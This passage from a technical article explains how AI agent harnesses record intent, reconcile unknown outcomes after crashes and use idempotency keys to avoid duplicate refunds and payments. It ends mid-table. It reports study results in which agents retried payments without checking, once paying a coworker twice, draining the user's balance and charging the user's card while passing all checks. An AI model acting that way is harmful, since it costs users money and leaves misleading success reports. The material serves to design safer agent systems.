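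The approval has to refer to the exact request. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system that saves the evidence for each agent decision before it releases the action. An early version tied a person's approval to an attempt, so an approval for 100 also counted for a different proposal of 1,000,000. The system had already passed its own audit. Arslan's first fix could still be bypassed in five ways, which suggests that the link between approval and request is easy to get wrong.

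An approval can also become outdated even when the request stays the same. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a company that approves an invoice payment, then blocks the vendor before the payment goes out. The paper's system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to the task's state at the time and does not act on the approval if that state has changed. This is why the refund record includes the payment's version and the earlier refunds.

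The expected evidence matters because a call can succeed and still make extra changes. In another of EffectMatch's examples, an agent marks an invoice as paid, and an automatic database rule also inserts a notification that nobody approved. The database reports success. EffectMatch compares the actual changes with the list the company approved beforehand, finds the extra one and rolls back both changes. Across twelve business tasks, it accepted every clean run and rejected all 39 combinations of task and deliberately introduced fault.

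The company can't roll back a refund at the payment company this way, but the harness can still check that exactly one refund of 120 euros exists. The expected result should come from the company's own rules or from the person who approved the refund, because if the model mistakenly requests 1,200 euros and also records 1,200 euros as the expected amount, the check will pass.

The before-image is empty because the company can't write an old balance back into the customer's bank account. For a file edit, the field would link to the file's previous contents. *L3M* saves these in Git, a version control system, before its file tools write anything. Git's periodic cleanup eventually removes the copies, so the link in an old record may no longer work.

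Some designs also store the agent's reasons. *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) is a draft internet standard for declaring these reasons at each step. The reasons may help an investigator, but a restarted harness doesn't need them to find the refund.

### From prepared to reconciled

An operation is prepared once the harness has saved its intent record, and dispatched once the harness sends the request. It then ends in one of three states.

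An operation has succeeded if the harness has evidence that the provider did the work, such as a refund number. It has failed only if the harness has evidence that the provider did nothing, for example because the payment company rejected the request. Otherwise, the outcome is unknown. Zhang's Agent libOS never treats a timeout, a missing reply or a dead process as proof that an action didn't happen.

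In *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested what happens when a program treats an unknown outcome as a failure. They simulated 50 cases in which a supplier did the work but the reply timed out. A program that switched to another supplier after every error duplicated the work in all 50. Their own system treated the timeout as unknown and stopped, so it caused no duplicates. It also stopped in another 50 cases where the timeout came before the supplier had done anything, because it couldn't distinguish the two situations. Retrying would have been safe in those cases.

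An unknown outcome often has no entry of its own. The harness can write "unknown" if the payment company's reply times out, but if the harness itself dies, the operation stays at "dispatched". The reconciliation functions in *KedgeFlow* (2026), a system for controlling what company agents may do, accept only operations with a saved "unknown" entry, so they can miss operations interrupted by a crash. A restarted harness should therefore treat every dispatched operation without an outcome as unknown.

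The harness reconciles an unknown operation by adding evidence that settles its outcome, such as the payment company's list of refunds on P-301. The operation then counts as succeeded or failed.

### Which write has to come first

The record is useful only if the harness writes its parts in the right order.

| What the harness writes | What has to wait for it | What can go wrong in the opposite order |
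|---|---|---|
| Before-image | The intent record that links to it | After a crash, the link leads nowhere |
| Intent record | Dispatch | The customer has a refund that the log lacks |
| Use of a one-time approval | Dispatch | Two processes send requests under the same approval |
| Dispatch mark | Dispatch | The log shows a sent refund as only prepared, so the next process sends it again |
| Outcome record | Passing the result to the model | The agent emails the customer about a refund, and after a crash nobody can find the result behind the email |

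The harness also has to wait for the provider's reply before writing the outcome record. If it writes "succeeded" and then crashes before sending the request, the next process will skip the refund and the customer will never get the money.

Some harnesses have no separate dispatch mark. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sets out 30 design decisions for harnesses, based on building one called Crewroom and testing ten others. Crewroom writes an entry before any tool with side effects starts, and another before anyone sees the result. After a crash, it labels a call that never started "outcome unknown", just like a call that may have run. For refunds, that would mean asking the payment company about requests that were never sent.

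A dispatch mark removes some of these cases but requires one more write. Some remain because the harness may die after saving the mark and before sending the request. The prepared state isn't quite proof that nothing happened either. KedgeFlow counts an operation that is claimed but not dispatched as unfinished, since the process that claimed it may still be alive and about to send the request. Before relying on "prepared", a new process has to make sure that the old one can no longer act.

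No order of writes can remove the gap between the payment and the outcome record, because they are separate operations in separate places. *Nexus* (2026) tested this by killing an agent after an outside service had saved a result but before the agent recorded it. The agent's journal couldn't show whether the work had happened. With a guard in place, the restarted agent paused instead of repeating the work. When the caller then chose to retry, the service did the work a second time.

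### What counts as saved

When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually holds the data in memory and copies it to disk a little later. The program can also force the data to disk and wait for the write to finish, which takes longer.

If only the harness process dies, the operating system still has the data and will write it to disk, but a power failure loses whatever is still in memory. Joshi states that "written" in Crewroom means handed to the operating system. The tests killed the process, then checked that the log was readable and that every call had a result or a stand-in for one. They support the claim that the log survives a killed process, but they don't cover a power failure.

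This may be a reasonable choice for a coding agent on a laptop, but it can lose the record of a refund. If the power fails just after the harness hands over the intent record and sends the request, the payment company can have paid the refund while the log on disk contains no intent record.

A crash can also leave half a line at the end of the log. Crewroom closes off the broken line and skips it when reading. That is safe if the harness forces each intent record to disk before sending the request, because half an intent record then means the request hadn't been sent. If the harness instead sends requests as soon as the operating system accepts the data, skipping the broken line may lose the only trace of a refund that went out.

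Forcing the data to a local disk doesn't help if the whole machine is lost. LogAct can keep its log in memory, which doesn't survive a crash, in a local SQLite database, which survives a reboot, or in a remote store, which survives the loss of the machine. A company whose agents move money probably wants the remote store, or at least a second copy elsewhere. Disks and file systems can also report a write as safe when it isn't, as Norris found with OpenZFS.

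### Three designs

Agent libOS uses a protocol that Zhang calls prepare, dispatch and settle. To prepare, the harness works out the exact target and arguments. Then, in a single database transaction, it checks the agent's permission again, reserves any one-time approval and any budget the call needs, and creates the intent. A crash therefore can't leave a reserved approval without an intent.

Just before dispatch, the harness rechecks the permissions and anything else that may have changed, such as the state of the target or the identity of the provider. After the call, it classifies the outcome as committed (succeeded), failed or unknown, and settles what it reserved. It releases the approval if it can certify that the provider call never started, but counts the approval as used if the outcome is unknown. In the account example, an unknown outcome would prevent the agent from sending a second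 refund under employee 17's approval, even if the model generated another refund request.

LogAct splits the same work among several components that share one log. Each entry has a type, and each component may write only certain types:

- The driver calls the model and writes the model's reply and the intention.
- Voters examine the intention and write their votes.
- The decider counts the votes and writes a commit or an abort.
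- The executor runs the action only after it reads a commit, and then writes the result.

In this design, an intention alone does not permit the executor to act. The executor runs code that the model wrote, so Balakrishnan and colleagues keep it on separate infrastructure where it can't write votes or commits.

LogAct allows only one intention in progress at a time. After a crash, the log therefore contains at most one action with an uncertain result, which makes recovery much simpler. The drawback is that the agent must wait for each action to finish before starting the next.

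Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that the world can change between an early vote and the action, so a voter can't approve a withdrawal just because the account has enough money at the time of the vote. Agent libOS's late check shortens this interval but doesn't eliminate it. If the provider supports it, putting the condition in the request itself is safer, as in "refund P-301 only if it is still at version 7".

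L3M's log has a single writer, which Eisenach and the other designers call the sequencer. Messages, model replies and tool results go into its queue. On each pass, the sequencer reads the queue, decides what the agent has to do next, stores those decisions, and only then starts the model call or the tools. It doesn't wait for them to finish, so the agent can handle a new message while a slow tool runs. After a crash, L3M closes whatever was open as it does when a user interrupts the agent, with no separate recovery procedure.

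This recovers the agent's conversation but doesn't establish what happened in external systems. According to the paper, a crash between an effect and its record can leave a call that the provider has to reconcile. Several tools can run at once, so there may be more than one such call.

All three designs write the intent first, and they differ mainly in how many actions they allow in progress at once. A harness could reasonably mix them by running lookups in parallel and allowing only one irreversible action at a time. The refund, the deletion and the email would then run one after another, and a crash could leave the outcome of only one of them uncertain.

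A log also needs protection from two processes that both act as if they are in charge. L3M stores its log on a Git branch and accepts a new entry only if nobody else has changed the branch in the meantime. Crewroom uses a lock file. In LogAct, a new driver records its takeover in the log. If that entry is at position 9 and an intention from the old driver is at position 10, every component ignores the intention. This doesn't stop an old executor that has already begun an action, so LogAct also needs outside services to reject the old executor or tolerate repeated requests.

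### What the records cost

Balakrishnan and colleagues measured LogAct on a small task in which an agent wrote, compiled and ran a C program. The agent produced about 80 KB of log in 30 seconds. About 70 KB of that was the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the harness gives the model. Everything else, including the intentions, votes and results, took up about 10 KB. LogAct logs only what is new at each step, so it doesn't repeat the prompt each time the harness calls the model.

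The model took most of the 30 seconds. Voting took the next largest share, though far less, and deciding took too little time to see on the chart. The model still took most of the time when the log was in a slower store spread over several regions. A task that reads long documents would produce a bigger log, but it would also spend more time in the model.

*Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) measured log writes at 39 to 56 microseconds in a test version that kept its log in memory, and at 6.34 milliseconds in a real product that used a database. A typical round of work in the test version took 4.6 to 29.2 seconds, depending on the model, so even the database write would add only about 0.1% to the shortest of these times.

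Waghmare and Sufi measured more directly how much time durability adds. They timed calls to a simulated supplier with their system's record of earlier requests stored in each of three places.

| Where the system kept its memory of requests | Median time per call |
|---|---|
| In the program's own memory | 201 microseconds |
| In a file, handed to the operating system | 352 microseconds |
| In a file, forced to the disk | 418 microseconds |

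Forcing the data to the disk took only 66 microseconds longer than handing it to the operating system. The tests ran on one fast workstation and included no power failure, so they don't show that the data would have survived one. But with a delay this short, it's hard to justify leaving the refund's intent record in the operating system's memory to save time.

The checks that accompany an intent record can take much longer than writing the record. On a benchmark of office-style tasks, LogAct's average time per task rose from 6.7 seconds with no protection to 10.6 seconds with a rule-based voter, and to 12.2 seconds with a second voter that used a language model. A company that wants intent records only for recovery doesn't need the voters.

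### One record or 5,000

A refund is one request, so it gets one record. The deletion tool sends 5,000 requests, and the harness can write one record for the whole job, one for each file, or one for each batch of files.

Using a single record for a whole batch leaves the most work for recovery. Balakrishnan and colleagues asked an agent to compute a checksum (a fingerprint of the contents) for each of 2,000 folders. The agent used a single block of code to loop over the folders, so the log held one intention for all of them. The researchers stopped it after 1,184 folders because it was running too slowly, and started a second agent to finish the job. The log didn't show how far the first agent had got, so the second counted the lines in the output file and then processed the other 816 folders without repeating any work.

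This worked because the job left a line for every finished folder. Other jobs leave less evidence. The Cordon system (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) hands a task to a person if a crash interrupts it partway through its commands, because the system can't prove how far the commands got.

For the deletion, the harness can check which files are left in the storage service. This works only if the record lists the 5,000 files by name. If the record contains only "delete everything in folder 8812", a restarted harness can't distinguish the files it should delete from ones a colleague has uploaded since. The list should also include each file's version, if the storage service tracks versions, so that the harness doesn't delete a new file that has the same name as an old one.

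The full list also shows the size of the job before it starts. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, an agent ran a cleanup command in a folder where it had permission to delete files. Cordon collected the deletions into one set and discarded the set because it exceeded the company's limit. Each deletion would have seemed harmless if checked on its own.

One record per file is the most precise option, because if the tool deletes files one at a time, a crash leaves the status of only one file uncertain. It requires 10,000 writes, an intent and an outcome for each of the 5,000 files, which adds about 63 seconds at 6.34 milliseconds per write. With Waghmare and Sufi's much faster storage, 5,000 durable calls would add about one second. If each request to the storage service takes 50 milliseconds, the deletion itself takes a little over four minutes, so even the 63-second delay is acceptable.

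Several processes that write to the same log can reduce the delay further. Janus groups their entries and forces them to the disk together, so they share one wait. This doesn't help a tool that deletes one file, waits for the record and then deletes the next.

Batches are a good compromise. The harness first saves the full list of 5,000 files, then writes an intent and an outcome for each batch of 500. These 20 further writes take about an eighth of a second even in the slower database. If the harness dies after 3,200 deletions, the log has six finished batches and a seventh without an outcome, so the next process has to check 500 files instead of 5,000.

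How many operations one record should cover depends on whether the harness can safely repeat them. For the file versions on the list, it can repeat a batch of deletions whose outcome is unknown. If the agent had to refund 5,000 customers, a batch of 500 with an unknown outcome could include anywhere from zero to 500 completed refunds, so each refund would need its own record, with its own key and outcome.

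## What does the record show after a crash, and how is an unknown outcome settled?

After a crash, a new process reads the log and has to decide whether to send the 120-euro refund request, leave it alone or ask the payment company about it. The right choice depends on how far the old process got.

### Where a refund can stop

*KedgeFlow* breaks the sending of a request into small steps. Its gateway, the part of the harness that holds the credentials for outside services, would handle the refund like this:

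1. It marks the one-time approval as used and saves the intent record in the same write.
2. It obtains a credential that the payment company will accept.
3. It checks the current rules again and saves a dispatch mark.
4. It contacts the payment company.
5. It receives the reply.
6. It saves the outcome record.

A crash can happen between any two consecutive steps, which gives five intervals. KedgeFlow's designers derived these intervals from the code and didn't run crash tests on them. The table below also covers crashes before the first step and after the last.

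| Where the harness dies | What the log holds | What may be true in the world | Safe next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it saves the intent | Nothing | No refund | Start the refund normally |
| After the intent, before it has a credential | Intent | No refund | Make sure the old process can't act, then start again |
| After it has a credential, before the dispatch mark | Intent | No refund, but a working credential exists | Cancel the credential, make sure the old process can't act, then start again |
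| After the dispatch mark, before it contacts the payment company | Intent, dispatch mark | No refund | Ask the payment company |
| After it contacts the payment company, before the reply | Intent, dispatch mark | The refund went through, failed, or is still in progress | Ask the payment company |
| After the reply, before it saves the outcome | Intent, dispatch mark | The refund went through or failed | Ask the payment company |
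| After it saves the outcome | Intent, dispatch mark, outcome | Whatever the outcome record states | Reuse the saved result |

The log is identical in the three rows where it holds a dispatch mark but no outcome, so a new process that has only the log must treat all three alike. The customer has not received the 120 euros in one of those rows but may well have in the other two.

Zhang reduces the stopping points to three cases for Agent libOS:

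- If no intent exists, the operation never reached the provider.
- If an intent exists and the harness can certify that dispatch never started, recovery abandons the intent.
- If dispatch may have begun, the outcome is unknown. Where necessary, the harness charges the budget for the most the call could have cost.

Agent libOS returns a reserved approval only if it can rule out dispatch. KedgeFlow is stricter and never returns a used approval, even when a saved outcome shows that the gateway sent nothing. This protects the company if the harness is wrong about the old process, but employee 17 must approve the refund again after a crash that changed nothing. For payments, the added protection is worth the repeated approval.

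On restart, Agent libOS reconciles its provider calls before it clears old approval reservations. If it cleared the reservations first, it could free the approval for a refund that had already gone out, and the agent could then use that approval for a second refund.

### Why the log can't settle the outcome

Suppose the harness saves its dispatch mark, sends the refund request and hears nothing. Two different histories fit this.

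| Event | The request gets lost | The reply gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| The harness saves the intent and the dispatch mark | Yes | Yes |
| The payment company receives the request | No | Yes |
| The customer gets 120 euros | No | Yes |
| The harness receives a reply | No | No |
| Log entries after the crash | Intent, dispatch mark | Intent, dispatch mark |

A rule that uses only the log gives the same answer whether or not the request arrived, but resending is right only if it didn't. A more detailed log wouldn't help, because an extra entry written just after sending would show that the request left the harness, but not that it arrived. Waiting longer helps if the reply is slow, but not if it is lost.

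Trofimov and Novikov connect this to a classical limit on running an operation exactly once. Over an unreliable connection, a program isn't guaranteed to find out within a fixed time whether its request took effect. Databases that share a transaction can tolerate this because each runs a recovery protocol that eventually determines the outcome. An outside tool runs no such protocol, so the outcome stays unknown until the tool offers a way to check it.

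### Three wrong guesses

Trofimov and Novikov's effect history separately records a program's attempts, the effects that took place in the world, and the program's observations, which can be "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown". It also records which attempts belong to the same logical operation, so a retried refund counts as a second attempt rather than a new refund.

The catalog lists eight anomalies, which are patterns that a safe history must not contain. A1 to A3 are the three wrong guesses described earlier for the unacknowledged invoice payment, and the table shows how they apply to the refund.

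| What the harness does | If the refund had gone through | If it hadn't |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the refund again | The customer gets 240 euros (A1, duplicated effect) | The customer gets 120 euros, as intended |
| Assumes success and closes the account | The customer has 120 euros, as intended | The customer never gets the money (A2, missing effect) |
| Asks the customer to return the money | The request at least matches a real payment | The customer is asked for money that never arrived (A3, orphaned compensation) |

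A3 differs from the other two because the error is acting without evidence. If the harness asks for the money back while the refund's outcome is unknown, that counts as an anomaly even if the refund turns out to have gone through. A compensating tool that first checks whether the refund exists, and acts only if it does, avoids A3 even though the outcome is still unknown to the harness.

A2 doesn't cover an agent that forgets the refund, which is a planning mistake. Dropping the whole task doesn't solve the problem either. If the refund did go through, that leaves a payment nobody has accounted for, which is another anomaly in the catalog (A4, uncompensated residue).

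### What the provider has to offer

According to Trofimov and Novikov, an outside tool can offer four ways out:

- It can accept a repeat of the request without acting twice and return the original result.
- It can answer questions about the status of an earlier request.
- It can keep a durable acknowledgment of what it did.
- It can offer a compensating action that checks the original outcome itself.

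A provider that recognizes a repeated request prevents a double payment, but unless it also returns the original result, the harness still can't determine whether to close the account or request a refund.

An experimental feature added to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2025 gives the harness a durable handle for a long-running task, which it can use to ask for the result later. But the reply that carries the handle can also get lost, and then the harness doesn't know whether the task started.

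*Nexus*, which describes a platform for running agents across cloud servers and users' devices, tested durable acknowledgments on an emulated Android phone. An agent tapped a button, and a proxy discarded the result before the cloud service received it. In all six runs, the service still listed the command as running although the tap had happened. Issuing a new command made the phone tap the button again, which brought the total from six taps to twelve.

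They then changed the phone's software to save a receipt before reporting and resend it until the service acknowledged it. All eight runs with this change, six of which included a fault, completed the original command with exactly one tap. Later commands had to wait for the receipt. After a lost result, the next observation took a median of 6.86 seconds, compared with 1.72 seconds without receipts. They didn't test a crash after the tap but before the phone saved the receipt, which would recreate the same uncertainty inside the phone.

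### At most once or at least once

If the provider offers none of these, the company has to choose which error to risk. Under at-least-once execution, the harness repeats an operation until it has confirmation, so the operation may run more than once. Under at-most-once execution, which LogAct aims for, the harness doesn't repeat an operation that may already have run.

*Idempotency and retries*, part of AWS's documentation for its tools for resuming interrupted programs, describes two ways to handle an interrupted step. By default, steps run at least once. The library starts saving a start mark and runs the step immediately, without waiting for the save to finish. After an interruption, it runs the step again. In at-most-once mode, the library waits until the start mark is confirmed saved before running the step, and after an interruption it raises an error instead of repeating the step.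 At-most-once mode applies the write-ahead rule in a commercial product, but developers have to turn it on.

The at-most-once setting applies to each attempt, so a separate retry policy can still run the step again. AWS therefore advises developers to turn off retries for operations such as card charges. The documentation's claim that this combination runs the step exactly once is too strong, because the charge never happens if the process dies after saving the start mark but before contacting the card company.

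In the account example, the harness should treat the three actions differently. It can run the deletion at least once, provided it names the file versions. It can also reasonably send the confirmation email at least once, because a second copy is a small nuisance and a missing one leaves the customer uninformed. It should run the refund at most once until someone has checked with the payment company.

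### Crash tests at the worst moment

The Nexus crash test described earlier compared four designs, running each one six times on a six-stage task. Each stage made an outside service save one entry. The crash came just after the service saved the entry for stage three, before the agent recorded the result.

| Design | What happened after the crash | Duplicate entries in six runs |
|---|---|---|
| No journal of completed stages | The agent started again from stage one | 18 |
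| Journal that pauses on an unknown outcome | The agent waited at least 30 seconds, then the caller told it to retry | 6 |
| Journal with stage three marked as safe to resend | The agent resent stage three, and the service saved it again | 6 |
| The same journal, with a service that recognizes repeats | The agent resent stage three, and the service returned its earlier receipt | 0 |

Without a journal, the agent repeated three stages in every run. The journal kept it from repeating the two stages whose results were recorded, but couldn't help with the third. Marking the stage as safe to resend made no difference while the service ignored repeats, so a wrong label there produced as many duplicates as a person's decision to retry. All 24 runs ended with the correct output, so a test that checked only the output would have found nothing wrong with any of the designs.

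A journal was enough to prevent duplicate entries when the crash came later. In another test, the researchers killed the process supervising the task after stage three's result was in the journal. Runs without a journal averaged six duplicate entries, while runs with a journal had none. The journal added just under a second to a healthy run of about seven seconds.

Waghmare and Sufi found a similar division of labor between the harness and the provider. They killed a program at one of three points: before a simulated supplier acted, after it acted but before it replied, and after the program received the reply but before it passed the reply on. When the program restarted, its settings gave priority to a different supplier. All 60 runs eventually reported success, but 25 of them had done the work twice.

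Twenty of those 25 came from programs that kept their record of requests only in memory, lost it in the crash, and gave the job to the other supplier. In the remaining five, the record survived on disk and the program went back to the original supplier, but that supplier didn't recognize repeat requests. There were no duplicates when the record was on disk and the supplier recognized repeats. These were scripted programs rather than agents, and the crashes were placed on purpose, so the counts don't indicate how often duplicates occur in practice.

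### Checking before retrying

To reconcile the refund, the harness compares the payment company's list of refunds on P-301 with the expected evidence in the intent record. If the refund isn't on the list, the harness may try again only once it can establish that the earlier attempt can no longer go through.

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a tool wrapper that waits briefly after an ambiguous reply and then checks whether the intended result exists. The check can return yes, no or unknown. If it returns yes, the wrapper reports success, and if it returns no, the wrapper resends the request with the same idempotency key.

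The experiment used 300 simulated tasks with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model. Each task was either to activate a customer's account and send a welcome message or to record an invoice. The simulator injected faults at three rates. At the highest, 35% of calls timed out after dispatch, and other calls returned outdated data, completed only partly or hit a conflict. Each figure in the table is the share of 25 runs in which the agent repeated an action it should have taken only once.

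| Task | Fault rate | Retry without checking | Check before retrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer | High | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% |
| Record invoice | High | 76% | 20% |

The comparison favors the wrapper because the researchers instructed the baseline agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The results therefore show that blind retrying is dangerous, but not how often an ordinary agent would do it.

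A separate test on the customer task suggests that most of the improvement came from checking. An agent that checked but never retried completed about 80% of the tasks and made duplicates in 20%. The full method, which checked and then retried if necessary, completed 72% and made duplicates in 28%. The baseline completed 58% and made duplicates in 42%. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues call the results of the two checking methods comparable. Retrying repairs some real failures, but it also gives the agent another chance to duplicate something.

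The wrapper also has a flaw that could account for some of the remaining duplicates. If the check keeps returning "unknown" until the attempts run out, the published algorithm reports failure, so the model may retry the whole action even if it already succeeded. A safer wrapper would report "unknown" and stop.

### What agents do when nobody tells them to retry

In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Roy Dipta (2026) tested this situation without such an instruction. They gave 16 models tasks in a simulated set of apps and made a necessary write return an error that left it unclear whether the write had gone through. On average, the agents mishandled the error in 49.7% of runs, either by repeating the write without checking or by failing to repeat one that hadn't gone through. About two-fifths of the mishandled runs produced a duplicate, and in about half, the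 app refused the repeat.

One task was to send 200 dollars to each of the user's eight coworkers through a simulated version of the payment app Venmo. The first payment, to a coworker called Alex, went through but returned an error. Lia and Roy Dipta describe two attempts by Claude Sonnet 5. In one, the agent looked up its payments to Alex, found the 200 dollars and moved on to the other seven coworkers. In the other, it paid Alex again without checking, so Alex received 400 dollars. This emptied the user's Venmo balance, and the agent charged the last coworker's payment to the user's card.

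Both attempts passed all eleven of the task's automatic checks. The checks confirmed that each coworker had received a payment of 200 dollars, so a second payment to Alex didn't cause a failure.

This fault lowered the scores of more capable models less. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 96.6% of the tasks without it and 96.2% with it, and GPT-6 Astra's score hardly changed. Qwen3.5 27B, a much weaker model, fell from 48.0% to 28.9%. But since the checks missed Alex's extra payment, a steady score doesn't prove that a model avoided duplicates. The same model also handled the same error correctly in one attempt and wrongly in the next, which is a good reason to build the check into the harness instead of relying on the model to think of it.

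### When the provider's answer misleads

In Lia and Roy Dipta's simulation, checking whether the write took effect before retrying always gives the right answer, because the write has already either gone through or been cancelled by the time the error arrives. With a real service, the write may still be in progress at that point, so the check can give the wrong answer.

Many providers keep copies of their data on several servers and update the copies one after another. A query sent soon after a change may reach a server that hasn't been updated and return old data, which is called a stale read. If the harness looks up P-301 one second after the refund, the list may be empty although the money has moved. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues' wrapper waits before it checks and can return "unknown" for this reason, but they acknowledge that it can't work properly if the check returns outdated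 data.

A request may also still be running. The Nexus researchers cancelled twelve-stage tasks after the third stage. Tasks that checked for cancellation before each stage stopped there, but tasks that didn't check completed all twelve stages, eight or nine of them after the cancellation had returned. The system listed both groups as cancelled. So if a harness gives up on a refund and then finds an empty list, the refund may still go through later.

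This makes a listed refund much stronger evidence than a missing one. Even a listed refund may not be the agent's, because an employee might have refunded 120 euros on P-301 by hand the same day. KedgeFlow accepts a match only if the provider's record carries the identity of the attempt. An expected value in the data isn't sufficient, and a reply of "pending" leaves the outcome unknown. KedgeFlow also requires protection against effects that arrive late before anyone issues a new approval or compensates.

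A deadline in the request can make an empty list of refunds more informative. If the payment company promises to reject the refund after 15:05, and its list is never more than ten minutes behind, an empty list at 15:16 shows that the refund didn't happen and won't. KedgeFlow's design describes deadlines that the provider enforces, but its current version doesn't support them. Without such a promise, the harness can only wait and check several times, which lowers the risk without removing it.

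### Stopping to ask a person

If the provider's answers don't settle the outcome, the harness should stop and ask someone. Agent libOS keeps the operation marked as unknown and can show the wider task as needing attention.

The person needs evidence too. In the Nexus crash test, the pause gave the caller time to investigate, but the caller was designed to retry without investigating, so duplicates still occurred.

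A bare question such as "Retry the refund?" doesn't give the employee enough information to decide. A useful request would include the intent record, the dispatch time, and each question the harness has put to the payment company, with the answers. The employee may also have sources that the harness lacks, such as the payment company's website, its phone support or the customer, who can say whether the money has arrived. They may decide that a possible second payment of 120 euros is cheaper than a long investigation, but that is a business decision the model shouldn't make on its own.

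### Letting the agent investigate

An agent can do some of this work itself. In LogAct, a restarted executor logs its restart instead of resuming the interrupted action, and the driver passes the log entry to the model. The model then proposes actions to inspect the log and the outside systems, and possibly to finish or undo the interrupted work. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this semantic recovery. Each proposal goes through the voters like any other action, so recovery steps also leave a record, and a voter can block a bad one.

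The test used the interrupted checksum job described earlier. The second agent read the first agent's log, worked out that its code was slow, and finished the job with replacement code that ran 290 times faster.

The job was also safe to repeat, because computing a checksum only reads the files and gives the same answer each time. If the second agent had miscounted the finished folders, it would have wasted some time or added a few extra lines to a file. The test is therefore weak evidence about refunds, where a wrong conclusion costs money. Balakrishnan and colleagues say they can't guarantee that semantic recovery will restore a clean state.

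### When the model rewrites the remaining steps

Even after the harness has settled every outcome, the model can cause duplicates by changing its plan. Suppose the agent runs a script to close the account, and the refund succeeds but the deletion fails. The model fixes the script and reruns it from the top. Many durable workflow systems would match the new script's refund to the saved one by its position in the sequence of calls. If the model has also changed the amount from 120 to 100 euros, such a system may return the saved result for 120 euros and continue as though the new request had run.

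Jiang, Pan and Wu (2026), in *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows*, propose a rule for this. Each call gets an identity based on its place in the code, its branch if several calls run in parallel, and the number of times that place has already run. When the revised script makes a call, the system compares it with the saved ones:

- If the identity and the contents match a saved call, the system returns the saved result.
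- If the identity matches but the contents differ, the system stops the script.
- If the identity is new, the system runs the call.

In the example, the script would stop at the changed refund, and the company would neither pay again nor record a refund of 100 euros that never happened. A separate check compares the old and new scripts before anything runs and rejects revisions that remove or edit a completed call. The system also reports completed calls that the new script skips, but lets the script finish by default.

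Jiang and colleagues tested the rule mainly on scripts that generate images and video, where each repeated call costs money. Across 22 repaired scripts, the system reused 258 saved calls with no duplicates. In a live test with six parallel image calls, the company paid for seven calls instead of twelve. The rule can be too strict. It also rejects a script when the model has only moved a completed call into a helper function, and someone then has to request another revision.

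The rule protects only calls with a saved outcome. It runs any other call, including one that the provider carried out just before a crash. The harness therefore has to reconcile unknown outcomes before a revised script starts.

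## How do idempotency keys prevent duplicates, and why do agents break them?

An idempotency key is an identifier, such as `8812-closure-refund-1` in the refund record, that the harness sends with a request and with every repeat of it. The provider uses the key to recognize repeats, so the harness can retry a request whose outcome is unknown without risking a second refund. This works only if every attempt carries the same key, and agents often change it.

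### What the provider does with a key

Suppose the payment company accepts keys and its first reply never arrives:

1. The harness chooses a key, saves it in the intent record and sends it with the refund request.
2. The payment company finds no earlier request with that key, so it notes that the request is in progress and pays the 120 euros.
3. It saves the result together with the key and replies, but the network loses the reply.
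4. The harness sends the same request again with the same key.
5. The payment company finds the key, skips the payment and returns the saved result.

The payment company Stripe works roughly this way. According to its *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of its API saves the status code and body of the first response and returns them for every repeat, even if the response was an internal server error. A repeat can therefore keep returning an error even though the refund went through, so Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to treat the outcome as unknown after such an error and look up the refund. In version 2, Stripe tries to complete the failed work when it receives a repeat.

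The payment company has to save the payment and the result in one step. If it paid first and crashed before saving the key, the repeat would look like a new request and the customer would get 240 euros. If it saved the result first and then crashed, it would report a refund that it never made. *Implementing Linearizability at Large Scale and Low Latency* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2015) describes RIFL, which avoids both errors by writing each change and the record of its completion to the same log in a single step. In the RAMCloud storage system, RIFL added 530 nanoseconds to a write that took 13.5 microseconds.

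Keys also prevent duplicates that an agent can't avoid by checking before it retries. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents on simulated services with occasional faults. In one case, a request timed out but took effect later, so an agent that checked too early found nothing and sent the request again. In another, the network delivered a single request twice and reported success, so the agent had no reason to check.

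When only a few operations accepted keys, four models caused duplicates in 61% of the late cases and 74% of the double deliveries. When every operation that wasn't already safe to repeat accepted keys, those figures fell to 9% and 7%. The key has to be on the first request, because a key sent only on the retry doesn't help the provider recognize the original.

### Simultaneous requests, changed arguments and expiry

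The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has been working on a common format for idempotency keys. The October version of *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) is still a draft, and many of its provisions for providers are recommendations. It warns that a client can't assume a provider respects a key without knowing that provider's rules.

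| Situation | IETF draft | Stripe, version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat after the original finished | Respond consistently with the completed request | Return the saved response |
| Repeat while the original is running | Return a conflict error | Return a conflict error |
| Same key with different contents | Return an error | Return an error |
| Repeat after the key has expired | Follow the expiry policy that the provider must publish | May run as a new request |

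If a new process starts while the old one is still alive, both can send the refund at the same time. Stripe tells a client that gets a conflict error to wait and try again with the same key, since a new key could start a second refund. AWS advises developers to treat a duplicate-request error as a success, because the first attempt has usually succeeded. That advice is too broad for a refund, because the first attempt may still be running and could fail.

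If the provider doesn't accept keys, the harness can at least prevent two of its own processes from sending the same request. tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* recommends a database table that allows each key only once. Both processes try to add the key, and only the one that succeeds sends the request. But if that process crashes after sending the request, the outcome is still unknown.

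The check for changed contents is useful with agents. If the model changes a refund from 120 to 100 euros and the harness sends the old key, Stripe refuses the request instead of returning the result for 120 euros. Stripe introduced this rule in 2015 (*Requests that reuse idempotency tokens but alter request parameters*). Before that, it returned an error only if a key was reused for a different kind of operation. The IETF draft lets a provider compare the whole request or only selected fields, so some providers may ignore a reworded description.

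Providers also delete keys after a while, and the periods differ:

| Provider | How long it keeps keys |
|---|---|
| Stripe, version 1 | At least 24 hours |
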